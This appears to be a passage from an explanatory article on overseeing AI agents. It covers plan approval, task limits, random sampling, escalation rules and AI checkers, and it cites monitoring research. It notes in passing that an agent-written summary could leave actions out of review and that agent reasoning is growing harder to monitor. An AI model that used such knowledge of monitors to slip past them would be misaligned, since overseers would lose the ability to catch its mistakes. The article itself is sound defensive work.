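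An overseer can approve a whole task instead of each action in it. People seem to examine plans more critically than single commands, and one decision can cover a lot of work. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes for review. Zhou could choose the agent's work beforehand and judge the results in the morning, without approving anything overnight.

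Reviewing plans also takes time. If the shop's 20,000 daily actions belong to 400 tasks of 50 actions each, spending three minutes on every plan takes 20 hours a day and requires five people, more than reviewing the 160 irreversible actions does. Plan approval is therefore most useful for long or unusual tasks, while a routine refund can follow a standard plan that someone approved months ago.

The agent may depart from an approved plan, and a plan to "clean up duplicate orders" sets few limits. The overseer could instead approve specific operating limits for each task, such as changes to only one table, no more than 300 deletions and no outgoing email. Software can check each of these while the agent works and pause it before a 301st deletion. The agent needs new approval to exceed the limits.

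### Sampling afterwards

Nobody reviews the shop's other 19,840 actions before they happen, but people can check some of them later. If they check 40 a day at random, which takes two hours, they have about a one-in-three chance each day of finding a fault that affects one action in 100, and an 87% chance over a five-day week. By then, though, about 1,000 faulty actions will have gone through, so the shop should rely on sampling only for actions it can still undo a week later.

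The sample has to be random, and the agent must have no influence over it. If people chose what to check from a daily summary written by the agent, they would never check an action the agent left out. Reviewers can add checks on new customers or large orders, but they should keep these separate from the random sample when they estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, since risky actions probably contain more mistakes.

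A company also needs to decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. Utah's rules put every prescription back under review after a critical failure. The shop could require approval for all refunds if reviewers find two wrong ones in a week, then reduce the checks again after 200 correct refunds. Without such a rule, a manager who has already cut the number of reviewers has a strong incentive to treat each error as an exception.

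### Automated review

Software is the only practical way to check all 20,000 actions before they take effect. A second AI model reads each action and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that this kind of monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but that many of the techniques are new and researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

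Before Anthropic offered its own checker, Zhou had begun building one at Nuro. It approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Automated review can therefore support human judgment as well as replace it. At Gusto, another company in Vorwerck's post, one team found that the checker had blocked an action in about 10% of the session records it analysed. Chad Kunsman, an engineer there, still approves each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for a post promoting the product, so their experience is better evidence of how companies combine human and automated review than of how often the checker is wrong.

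Companies will probably depend more on automated review as agents do more work. In a letter to the British prime minister dated 30 November 2026, reported by Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote that each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If the shop's agents became 12 times as active, its irreversible actions alone would need 24 reviewers instead of two. AISI's leaders warned that when AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems. Mistakes those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models.

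The checkers may also become less dependable, because many read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

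A company that tested its checker in January therefore can't assume it will work as well on a model released in December. Each time the company changes the agent's model, it could run the same harmful test commands, along with some new ones, and send more actions to people for review if the checker catches fewer of the commands. It should keep the limits on spending and deletion even if the checker does well, because a payment system can refuse a $51 refund without evaluating the agent's reason for it.
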